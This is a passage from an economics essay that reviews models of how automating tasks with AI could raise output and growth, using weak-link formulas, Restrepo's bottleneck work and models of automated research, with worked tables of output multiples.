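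Suppose that each of 100 workers can make one unit of goods or play one concert a year, and that people want goods and concerts in equal numbers, so σ is 0. At first, fifty work in factories and fifty play music. If factory productivity rises tenfold, most of the factory workers can become musicians, and the economy produces 91 units of each instead of 50. Another tenfold rise increases output to 99 units of each, a gain of only 9%. By then, 99% of workers are musicians and people spend 99% of their money on concerts. However productive factories become, output can never quite reach double its original level. If the factory workers could not play an instrument, output would not rise at all, because people have no use for more goods without more concerts.

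Real economies are less rigid. Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, found that in the United States, the prices of technologically stagnant industries rose and their real output fell relative to other industries. People evidently buy less of what becomes expensive, so σ is above 0. But the stagnant industries' share of the economy grew over the second half of the twentieth century, as one would expect if σ is below 1, and this shift lowered overall productivity growth.

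Aghion and colleagues replace Baumol's two sectors with automated and human tasks. In their model, growth depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

### Making some tasks free

How large can the total gain be? Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at one group of tasks and nothing else changes. Let Y₁ be the output of those tasks and Y₂ the output of all the others. Total output Y then satisfies

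Y^ρ = a₁Y₁^ρ + a₂Y₂^ρ

where a₁ and a₂ are weights and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. In competitive markets, each group's share of total costs equals its share of the sum on the right. Call the first group's share s. As Y₁ grows without limit, Y₁^ρ shrinks to zero because ρ is negative. The second term does not change, so Y^ρ falls to (1 − s) times its old value. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

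new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and output behaves like the average speed of a trip. If a trip has ten stages of an hour each and one becomes instantaneous, the trip takes nine hours and the average speed rises by 11%. If nine stages become instantaneous, the speed rises tenfold, but it remains finite as long as one stage still takes an hour.

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Infinitely productive software would therefore raise output by 0.9% at σ = 0.3, 2% at σ = 0.5 and 6% at σ = 0.75. In May 2026, Jones gave a Stanford audience the rule of thumb that an infinite amount of any task raises GDP by that task's present share. The rule works for small shares and σ near 0.5.

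Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, by which they mean anything a remote worker with a computer could do. They assume that two thirds of GDP pays for labour and that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. The formula then gives a gain of 19% at σ = 0.3, which they report as 18%. Output rises by 50% at σ = 0.5 and becomes 3.4 times as large at σ = 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, where AI replaces half of all inputs and raises GDP by 19%, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2.

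These results are correct within their scope, but the software case covers only the tasks that software performs today, so it is not a forecast of what AI programmers would do for the economy. If programs became free, firms would also use them for bookkeeping, scheduling and other work that people do now, and the share s would grow. The cognitive case is a better guide to AI that can do office work.

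### Putting the displaced workers back to work

In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, the remaining tasks get no extra workers or machines. The office workers whose work becomes free had earned a third of GDP, and in effect they produce nothing afterwards.

Erdil and Besiroglu make the opposite assumption. They imagine a fixed stock of inputs, I, that the economy can assign to any task. All tasks are equally important, so at first each gets the same amount, and output is A × I, where A measures productivity. Then all but a share f of the tasks become free. The economy moves its entire stock of inputs to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/f times as much as before. Output is now

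Y = A × (f × (I/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = A × I × f^(−1/(1 − σ))

If a tenth of tasks remain and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold rise in this case. With equal tasks, f is the same as 1 − s, so their formula becomes f^(−σ/(1 − σ)), and the two exponents differ by exactly one:

1/(1 − σ) − σ/(1 − σ) = 1

The extra factor of 1/f comes from moving inputs out of the automated tasks and into the remaining ones. Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over ten tasks, σ is 0.5, and nine of the tasks become free. If the 90 displaced workers stop working, output rises tenfold. If they join the ten people on the last task, that task has ten times as many workers, and output rises another tenfold, to 100 times its original level. The same reasoning applies to unequal tasks as long as all inputs are interchangeable, because a group of tasks that accounts for a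 share s of costs then also uses a share s of the inputs.

Both exponents already appear in the weak-links literature. Aghion and colleagues use the larger one to show how automation concentrates labour on fewer tasks, and Jones and Tonetti use it to measure past automation. But when Jones and Tonetti consider a case where machines can never do 5% of tasks, they use the smaller one and get a multiple of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3. If workers moved to the remaining tasks, the multiple would be 72. People who agree about weak links and how many will remain can therefore still disagree twentyfold about the size of the gain, depending on whether they assume workers move.

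### Which assumption is more realistic?

Over a few years, it is often reasonable to assume that inputs do not move between sectors. A programmer cannot become an electrician in a month, and a data centre cannot provide childcare. Moving workers also does not increase the supply of some scarce inputs, such as land. When the automated sector is small, whether its inputs move makes little difference in absolute terms. At σ = 0.5, free software adds 2% to output if the inputs once used to make it stay idle and 4% if they move to other sectors.

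It seems unlikely that a large part of the workforce would stay idle for decades while the remaining work was well paid and short of workers. Baumol's own explanation requires workers to be mobile, since musicians' wages rise only because musicians could take other jobs. But Erdil and Besiroglu assume that every input can do every task equally well, which is too generous for most real cases.

Suppose, as an intermediate version of the cognitive case, that office work, physical work and capital each account for a third of costs, and that office work becomes free. The displaced office workers can do physical work, which doubles the labour available for it, but labour cannot replace capital. In the longer run, investment can expand capital until its ratio to output is the same as before.

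| When office work becomes free, output is multiplied by | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers stay idle | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Displaced workers do physical work | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Capital also grows in step with output | 2.7 | 4.0 | 16 |

In the last row the multiple is 2^(1/(1 − σ)), with a base of 2 because half of labour's tasks remain. The exponent is the same as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, but the relevant share is now that of *labour's* tasks, because investment can expand everything that capital does.

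At σ = 0.5, a 50% gain thus becomes a fourfold gain once workers and capital adjust. That is still a level effect, and it would take a long time because the capital stock also has to quadruple. The fourfold figure also assumes that accountants would be as good at physical work as the people who do it now. If they were half as productive, the figure in the middle row at σ = 0.5 would be 1.8 instead of 2. I would therefore treat the first row as an estimate for the early years and the last as an optimistic estimate for the long run.

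Both formulas also assume that AI does nothing to improve the tasks that remain. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that people often do tasks jointly with AI, so better AI could raise output in the bottleneck tasks too. The effect could be large because, once all other tasks are free, total output is proportional to the output of the remaining tasks, so a 20% improvement in all of them raises total output by 20%. Coey also expects firms to direct research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve machines at every task together.

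### What would make output ten or a hundred times larger?

The table compares the two formulas for equal tasks. In each cell, the left number applies if displaced inputs stay idle, and the right number applies if they move to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks left | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 / 2.4 | 1.3 / 2.7 | 2 / 4 | 8 / 16 |
| 20% | 1.5 / 7.5 | 2.0 / 10 | 5 / 25 | 125 / 625 |
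| 10% | 1.8 / 18 | 2.7 / 27 | 10 / 100 | 1,000 / 10,000 |
| 5% | 2.1 / 42 | 3.6 / 72 | 20 / 400 | 8,000 / 160,000 |
| 1% | 3.2 / 316 | 7.2 / 720 | 100 / 10,000 | 1 million / 100 million |

Solving the formulas for f gives the largest share of tasks that can remain if output is to reach a given multiple.

| Output multiple | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times, inputs idle | 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% | 46% |
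| 10 times, inputs move | 16% | 20% | 32% | 56% |
| 100 times, inputs idle | 0.000001% | 0.002% | 1% | 22% |
| 100 times, inputs move | 2.5% | 4% | 10% | 32% |

If inputs can move, a tenfold gain requires far less than full automation, even when σ is low. A hundredfold gain requires machines to take over at least 90% of tasks when σ is 0.5 or less. If inputs stay idle and σ is 0.3 or less, both gains require almost complete automation.

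Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that σ would have to be below about a third to block a massive increase in output. But with a tenth of tasks not yet automated, their formula gives a 32-fold gain at σ = 1/3, and a tenfold gain even at σ = 0, because the remaining tasks get ten times the inputs. Low substitutability can therefore keep the gain in this case below a hundredfold, but not below tenfold.

The share of tasks in these tables has to mean a share of the economy's spending on inputs *today*. Jones and Tonetti estimate, from ChatGPT's classification of lists of tasks, that machines already did 81% of tasks in US private business in 2023, although capital earned only 42% of income. If machines did 95% of tasks, workers' share would fall from 19% to 5%, and the labour available for each of their remaining tasks would rise 3.8-fold, not twentyfold. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, infinitely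 productive machines at all the other tasks would then multiply today's output by about 8.5 at σ = 0.3 and 25 at σ = 0.5. The table's row for 5% gives 72 and 400 when inputs move. Applying that row to a forecast that "AI will do 95% of tasks" therefore counts the gains from past automation a second time.

### How many machines would it take?

The largest multiples in the table also depend on the assumption that the supply of machine work is unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that if AI added only nine times the present inputs to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even under full automation.

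The model of Aghion and colleagues shows how much this matters for partial automation. Machines are spread evenly over the automated tasks and workers evenly over the rest, and one machine does as much as one worker. The table gives output relative to an economy without machines, at σ = 0.5.

| Machines per worker | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
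| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 100 | 10,000 |

With one machine per worker, automating more than half of the tasks would lower output, because each automated task would have too few machines. Firms would stop before that point. Automating another task raises output only if each automated task already has more machines than each remaining task has workers.

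In this model, output cannot exceed what all the machines and workers would produce if they were perfect substitutes, so a hundredfold gain requires at least 99 machines per worker. If people still do a tenth of the tasks, even a thousand machines per worker produce only a 93-fold gain. Fewer machines would be needed if each outperformed a person, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing hardware of 2023 could not have matched even the US workforce. Even if the software arrived all at once, most of a hundredfold gain would have to wait for new chips, robots and power plants.

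### Why the last tasks bring the largest gains

Suppose machines take over ten equal tasks one at a time, making each free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. If displaced workers stay idle, automating the first task raises output by 11% and automating the ninth doubles it. If they move to the remaining tasks, automating the first raises output by 23% and automating the ninth quadruples it.

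The reason is the cost disease. The first task accounts for 10% of costs when machines take it over. By the time only two tasks remain, each accounts for half of all costs, because the others have become free. Each halving of the share of tasks left multiplies output by the same factor. Cutting that share from 2% to 1% therefore raises output by the same proportion as cutting it from 100% to 50%, even though it means automating only 1% of the economy's tasks instead of 50%.

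Jones illustrates this with a chain of twenty links, where making seventeen of them infinitely strong can have only modest effects. If the displaced workers stay idle, the formula gives a 61% rise in output at σ = 0.2. If they instead reinforced the other three links, output would rise almost elevenfold. The effects are therefore modest only when σ is low and workers cannot easily change tasks.

The same pattern can appear within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the fact that radiologists do much more than read scans. If machines take over three quarters of the tasks in a job, wages can rise because the remaining tasks can become more valuable, but wages fall if machines take over every task, as they might for taxi drivers.

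In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones concludes that the large gains come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. How long that takes depends on how hard the last tasks are to automate, which the formulas don't specify. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, and their examples include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Self-driving cars are evidence that the last steps can be slow, since driverless vehicles raced in a contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, more than twenty years ago, in 2005.

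Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes this timetable. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of Jones and Tonetti's examples that growth requires, mainly because learning now carries over from one task to another. It accepts that people might keep doing dementia care or sport, but argues that industrial expansion needs neither. That is a reasonable objection to treating every hard-to-automate task as a bottleneck. But the forecast depends on robots matching a typical person at general physical work by the end of the decade, and progress on cognitive benchmarks is only indirect evidence that they will.

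How quickly a level effect arrives determines whether it looks like fast growth. A 50% gain adds about four percentage points to yearly growth if it is spread over one decade, and about two points if it is spread over two decades. A 19% gain over two decades adds 0.9 points, which is small compared with forecasts of explosive growth but would be a large change for an economy that has grown at 2% for 150 years. Erdil and Besiroglu expect a hundredfold gain to produce explosive growth unless it takes much longer than a decade. They concede that long delays are possible and consider this argument weaker than their others.

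Even slow automation could eventually produce fast growth. If machines took over one of the ten equal tasks every five years, with σ at 0.5, enough machines, and workers able to move between tasks, output would rise a hundredfold in 45 years, an average of 11% a year. Growth would increase from about 4% a year in the first five years to 32% a year in the last five.

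## Must every task be automated for growth to continue or speed up?

Growth can continue indefinitely while people still do some tasks, but only if the economy does not need ever more output from those tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is constant and below 1, the economy always needs more. A single task that only people can do then eventually stops growth, unless people keep getting better at it. Under some other production functions, such a task need not stop growth. Growth can also be fast for decades while automation is incomplete, and in some models it stays fast even though automation never finishes.

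### Bottleneck work and supplementary work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, describes an economy that has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. Both people and computers can contribute to each task:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of the task done, L is the labour spent on it, Q is the computing power spent on it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one worker. For physical work, the computers control machines, and Q also includes energy. α is finite but may be enormous. Output depends on the amounts of all tasks, with constant returns to scale. The number of people is fixed, while the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

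Restrepo calls a task *bottleneck work* if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of the task done or its marginal product also grows without limit. He calls a task *supplementary work* if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and feeding people. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

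Few tasks are supplementary in the models discussed so far. In the formula with a constant σ, every task is a bottleneck at any finite σ, even above 1. At σ = 2, for example, output can grow without limit while the number of concerts stays the same, but the value of one more concert rises with the square root of output. Concerts are supplementary only if there is a limit to what people would give for one more, however rich they become.

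The argument that machines must enter every bottleneck task starts by supposing that only people do one of them. The number of people is fixed, so the amount of the task done cannot keep growing, and its value must rise without limit as output grows. The cost of doing it with computing power does not rise without limit, because α is finite, so machines eventually become the cheaper way to get more of it.

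Suppose output is √(goods × repairs), 100 people do one repair each, and computers make all the goods. One unit of computing power makes one unit of goods, and replacing a repair worker takes three. Computers start doing repairs once computing power passes 300 units, because one more repair is then worth more than three units of goods.

| Computing power | Output if only people do repairs | Output if machines can do them too |
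|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 | 173 | 173 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,973 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 288,762 |

In the middle column, a hundredfold increase in computing power raises output only tenfold, because computing power and labour multiply each other and labour is fixed. In the right column, output above the threshold is 0.29 × (Q + 300), where Q is now total computing power. The two inputs have become additive, with each worker counting as three units of computing power. Restrepo proves that this happens in the long run with any production function that has constant returns to scale. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. (If computers also do research, it grows faster than that, but still not explosively.)

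Supplementary work can stay entirely human without slowing this growth. Suppose output is instead G + GC/(G + C), where G is goods and C is concerts, and 100 musicians play one concert each. Another concert adds 0.83 units of output when the economy makes 1,000 units of goods and 0.98 when it makes 10,000, and it can never add more than 1. If a machine concert takes three units of computing power, which could make three units of goods, nobody will ever automate concerts, because making the goods would add more to output.

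Restrepo suggests only as a possibility that most human work is not important enough to automate, though Fortune (2026) reported it as his claim. The model does not determine how much of today's work is supplementary.

Workers gain little from the growth in either case. In the example, a repair worker's wage rises to 0.87 units and then stays there, because that is the value of the computing power the worker saves. Labour's share of income falls from 50% to 3% by the time computing power reaches 10,000 units. Restrepo's figures give an idea of when this might start to matter. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Matching eight billion brains would require 8,000 to 8 million times as much computing power. At the ten-month doubling time that Trammell and Korinek report for Nvidia's chips, that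 growth would take 11 to 19 years.

### Why comparative advantage does not reserve work for people

David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage implies that a country that is worse at producing everything still gains from trade by specialising in what it is least bad at. By the same reasoning, people might keep some bottleneck work, in the tasks where machines have the smallest lead.

In the repair example, people all specialise in repairs. But with 10,000 units of computing power, the most efficient plan includes about 1,717 repairs. People can supply only 100, so machines do the other 94%. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's principle requires only one of two trading partners to specialise. When one partner is far larger than the other, it produces both goods, and its costs set the price.

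Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people can do something useful, but not that they will have a task of their own or a wage that grows with the economy.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computing power can replace every kind of work. They give the example of athletes, whose work is valuable because a human does it. But they also argue that Restrepo assumes more than he needs to. He needs to assume only that machines can do *some* set of tasks whose expansion allows output to grow without limit.

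This seems right, but the size of the set depends on σ. If σ is constant and below 1, the set has to include every task. If σ = 1, it can leave some out, but growth is then slower. For example, if people keep doing tasks that earn 10% of income, and everything else grows by 10% a year, output grows by about 9%.

Thompson and colleagues also object to the assumption of constant returns. Restrepo's production function covers both what the economy can make and what people want, so constant returns imply that people keep wanting things in the same proportions as they get richer. But richer people spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment. If they insisted on human providers, some work that Restrepo lists as supplementary could turn out to be a bottleneck. Classifying work as bottleneck or supplementary therefore partly means predicting the tastes of people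 far richer than anyone is today. Scarce materials such as rare earths could also limit growth regardless of AI.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes human verification as a different bottleneck. As AI systems do more work, people have to check that the results are what they wanted, because unchecked output may be worthless or harmful. Restrepo's model would treat verification as one more task, so his result holds if machines can do it reliably at a finite cost. If only people can do it, his first assumption fails. Growth theory cannot settle which is true, because that depends on what AI will be able to do.

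Restrepo also assumes that computing power keeps growing, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that it will. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. These figures are old, and the graphics chips that run AI have kept improving for longer. Computing power can also grow without cheaper chips, because the economy can build more of them, as in the AK model, provided they earn enough to pay for their replacement. If they don't, computing power could stop growing before machines take over all the bottleneck work. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision tasks in which human labour stays cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year.

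Restrepo's claim that workers as a group cannot lose is weaker than it sounds. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and earn what they earned before, but he accepts that this fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or other scarce resources. Thompson and colleagues add that he starts from an economy with no automation, so his argument does not show that workers would gain compared with today.

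### Automation that never finishes

At σ = 0.5, output quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves, if machines are plentiful and workers can move between tasks. If that share falls by a constant percentage every year, output grows at a constant rate, even though the share never reaches zero. Aghion and colleagues simulate such an economy, with automation as its only source of growth. It grows at a steady 2% a year. People do a shrinking part of the work but still earn about two thirds of income, because their tasks stay scarce and expensive.

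If machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, yearly growth is (1 − θ)^(−1/(1 − σ)) − 1.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Growth, σ = 0.3 | Growth, σ = 0.5 | Growth, σ = 0.75 | Tasks left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 61% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 11% | 23% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 16% | 23% | 52% | 0.5% |

Growth can thus be several times faster than today's even if full automation never arrives. But the number of machines has to keep up, and it cannot grow faster than sA − d, the growth rate of a fully automated economy that saves a share s of its output. In the earlier AK example, that limit is 20% a year, even if the table gives a higher rate.

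Aghion and colleagues note, crediting Restrepo, that when automation exceeds this limit, the economy turns into the AK model and capital's share tends towards all of income. Trammell and Korinek explain that if there are too few machines to fill all the tasks machines can do, people work on those tasks as well, and each new machine replaces workers one for one. An economy that never automates every task can therefore grow as fast in the long run as one that does. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model of innovation in which even a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough.

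However, if machines also get better at the tasks they already do, capital's share of income, the growth rate or both generally rise over time instead of staying steady. Aghion and colleagues also assume the pace of automation instead of explaining it. Automating 5% of the remaining tasks each year might become harder if the easy ones are automated first.

### Machines that build machines while people serve consumers

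The industries that make machines could be fully automated while the rest of the economy is not. *Weak point in most important century*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, suggests that explosive growth might need AI to advance only a few things, such as computers, solar panels, space probes, and robots for mining and manufacturing.

*Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) gives an example in which robot factories combine ordinary machines with work done by people or robots, and the elasticity of substitution σ between machines and work is 0.5. Even with unlimited machines, one unit of work yields at most two units of robot services. If a robot does a fraction ν of a person's work, one robot can therefore produce at most 2ν new ones. When ν is one half or less, robots cannot replace themselves without human help. In that case the economy never builds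 robots, long-run growth is zero, and labour keeps half of income. When ν is above one half, robots and machines can produce more of themselves without human help, and growth continues without new inventions if some households are patient enough to save.

Crossing this threshold requires more automation than the essay's short list suggests. Ray and Mookherjee's condition for growth requires automating the production of at least one essential capital good and of the robots needed, directly or indirectly, to make it. If robots need steel, chips and transport, the work in those industries must be automated too.

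People could still do essential work in consumer services. A stock of machines that grows by 30% a year is 190 times as large after twenty years. Suppose consumer industries start with as many machines as workers, then keep the same workforce and a constant share of all machines. Under the production function with equal weights, consumption after twenty years is twice its original level if σ = 0.5, 14 times if σ = 1 and 55 times if σ = 2.

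At σ = 0.5, people would build enormous numbers of machines that hardly raised their consumption. They would have little reason to keep investing unless they valued machines for another purpose, such as military power. This route to fast growth is therefore most plausible when σ in consumer services is 1 or more, or when machines become much better at helping the people who provide those services.

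### Can new tasks keep people ahead?

Production would also never be fully automated if new tasks appeared as fast as machines took over old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, find that machines end up doing everything if the long-run cost of capital is low enough relative to wages. Otherwise, the economy can settle into steady growth, with people moving to new tasks in which they have an advantage.

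How much work is left for people depends on how quickly machines learn new tasks. Suppose that each year new tasks replace 2% of the existing ones, and that people do each new task until machines can take it over. If that takes twenty years, people do 33% of all tasks at any time. If it takes five years, they do 10%, and if it takes one year, they do 2%.

Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities. Once machines have all of these abilities, they can do any new task as soon as it appears. Trammell and Korinek see many modern office jobs as specialised versions of what people once called a "scribe" or a "philosopher", which suggests new job titles draw on old abilities.

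The reply is convincing about what machines could do, but it doesn't cover tasks that people value because a person does them. Until machines have all these abilities, new tasks are still a good reason to distrust forecasts based on counts of today's tasks that AI can do. Trammell and Korinek themselves warn that such counts may greatly underestimate how far away full automation is.

### Models that end in full automation

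Growth may not require full automation but could still lead to it. In Ray and Mookherjee's main theorem, which assumes that machines can do every task, every sector that keeps growing becomes fully automated in the limit. The number of workers is fixed, so as a sector grows without end, human work's share of the total approaches zero. People can still have jobs in such a sector, and under some conditions their wages can rise without limit.

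Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which AI learns each task from data generated by doing that task. Human workers produce some of this data, so they help train the machines that replace them. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data and η is between 0 and 1. At η = 0.5, a hundred times as much data makes the machine ten times as productive.

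If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is at most 1/η, the economy becomes fully automated in the limit. Because 1/η is above 1, this always happens when tasks are complements (σ below 1). If automation stopped at some task, data on that task would keep accumulating until machines were good enough to take it over. When σ is above 1/η, automation can remain partial, because production concentrates on the tasks with the most data and machines' lead in those tasks keeps growing. Even then, the economy becomes fully automated if data from each task improves machines at other tasks, directly or through a chain of intermediate tasks.

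Reaching the limit can take a very long time. If the stock of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do declines as a power law. For example, it might fall from 10% after 20 years to 5% after 40 and 2.5% after 80, halving each time the elapsed time doubles. People keep these last tasks because machines are more useful elsewhere. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar choice inside firms, which automate only part of a job when full automation would be expensive or unreliable.

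If capital can accumulate, however, Farboodi and colleagues find that output becomes infinite in finite time, even when tasks are strong complements. Both findings assume that enough data can make machines arbitrarily productive at any task. The model is therefore evidence that profit-seeking firms would eventually automate whatever they could, but we can learn little from it about work that the law or consumers reserve for people.

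### Services that buyers want from people

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, asks which roles people might keep after AGI. Trammell and Korinek list his examples: services such as childcare where people value human connection, sport and the arts, religious services, and human oversight of the values that AI systems follow. Unlike the other examples, oversight might be needed more as the number of AI systems grows, which would make it a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense.

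Such preferences clearly exist. In an interview published by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2026), the economist Adam Ozimek says there are more musicians today than at any other time in data going back to at least 1850, although recordings have replaced live music in many settings. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* describes a supposed Picasso that sold for $2 million and turned out to be a forgery. Its owner was unhappy even though it was a perfect visual copy.

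Neither case shows that human-made services will remain a large part of the economy. The number of musicians could rise simply because the population grows, and the trade in genuine Picassos creates few jobs. Trammell and Korinek compare human work to horses and sailboats, which people still spend money on even though engines now do most of the work they once did.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable even in therapy or medicine. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were an AI as good as a team of the world's best, always available and never tired. This argument is strong where people mainly want a result, such as recovery from an illness, but much weaker for sport.

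Whether these preferences would hold back growth depends on how much people would pay for human-made services as they got richer. Suppose these services account for 5% of spending and use only labour, while machines increase the output of everything else a hundredfold.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output multiple, same number of service workers | 17 | 79 | 91 |
| Share of spending on these services | 84% | 5% | 0.5% |
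| Output multiple, 20 times as many service workers | 83 | 92 | 95 |
| Share of spending on these services | 21% | 5% | 2% |

The lower rows assume that 5% of workers provide these services at first and that everyone else joins them. A preference for human-made services then reduces the hundredfold gain only slightly, even at σ = 0.5. It would be a serious obstacle only if σ were low and few people could learn to do the work, or if people insisted on human providers for a much wider range of services than in Korinek's examples.

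### Explosive growth before automation is complete

The post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* argues that law and consumer preference will keep some tasks human, but that a boom will come anyway. For example, it reports that the company DoNotPay received threats of criminal charges when it planned to have GPT-4 instruct a lawyer in court. To test how much such barriers matter, the post adds a cap on the share of tasks that machines could ever do to a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, in which larger AI training runs let machines do more tasks.

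| Ceiling on automation | How long growth stays at 10% or more | Peak growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | without end | 85% |
| 95% | 47 years | 71% |
| 90% | 34 years | 60% |
| 80% | 14 years | 44% |
| 60% | 10 years | 23% |
| 40% | 5 years | 12% |
| 20% | never reaches 10% | 6% |

In most of these runs, growth first reaches 10% in 2037 or 2038. With a ceiling of 40%, it does so in 2044. In further runs, machines can eventually do everything, but some tasks need far more computing power than others. If a tenth of tasks need a million times more, growth peaks at 59% and full automation arrives nine years after growth first reaches 10%.

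The post concedes that the slowest-growing task sets the growth rate in the long run. The boom therefore raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, and its size can be compared with the gain from the formula for partial automation in which workers and machines move to the remaining tasks. In the run where automation is capped at 90% of tasks, output grows by at least 10% a year for 34 years, which multiplies it by 25 or more. With 90% of tasks automated, the formula allows a hundredfold gain at σ = 0.5, so the run is plausible. At σ = 0.2 it allows only an 18-fold gain, and other technical progress would have to supply the rest. The post gives no value for σ, although its conclusion depends on it.

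There is little reason to trust the exact growth rates. With no ceiling and no unusually difficult tasks, growth peaks at 85% in one set of runs and at 109% in the other. Increasing the share of unusually difficult tasks from 30% to 50% sometimes *raises* the peak. But the general argument depends only on a large level effect that arrives quickly.

The argument is weaker on speed. The post's ceilings limit only how far automation goes, but laws, customers and the time needed to build robots could slow it well before it reaches any ceiling. At σ = 0.5, automating 80% of tasks raises output 25-fold. If that takes 14 years, growth averages 26% a year, but if it takes 50 years, growth averages 6.6%. To average more than 10%, the whole process, including building the machines, has to take less than 34 years.

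## What changes when research is automated too?

In most of the models above, technology stays constant or improves at a rate chosen in advance. But machines that can do every kind of work can also do research. Better technology then makes machines more productive, and the extra output can be used for more research. Whether this loop makes growth speed up without limit depends mainly on how much researchers duplicate one another's work and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

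### How research turns into growth

Charles Jones introduced the standard formula in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the paper that started the semi-endogenous literature. Trammell and Korinek write it as

g = c × L^λ / A^β

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, A is its present level, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures crowding. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because some repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of technology halves the growth that a given number of researchers can achieve if β = 1, and cuts it to an eighth if β = 3.

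For g to stay constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. Technology therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that λ/β is 0.32 for the US economy, or about a third. At a third, research effort has to grow 3% a year for technology to grow 1%, and each doubling of technology takes eight times as much effort as the last. The growth accounting in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* implies a similar ratio, 0.38.

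The true ratio could be higher for AI. Trammell and Korinek cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. If so, effort has grown more slowly than the number of researchers, and λ/β is about 0.6. A company that can run any number of copies of its best model would not face this decline.

World history gives the formula some support. Before about 1900, more output allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas. In a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out that the world population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More output stopped leading to more people when richer families began to have fewer children.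 Machines that do research would restore the link between output and ideas, because an economy can turn output into machines. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this account a moderately strong argument for explosive growth, but they accept that institutions may have mattered more than the number of people. Historians' population figures for the distant past are also rough.

### Automating research alone

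Suppose that machines take over all research, while production still needs people and output is proportional to A times the population. The stock of machines grows with output, so research effort now grows at the rate of technology plus the rate of population. If population grows at rate n, then

g = (λ/β) × (g + n), which gives g = n × (λ/β) / (1 − λ/β)

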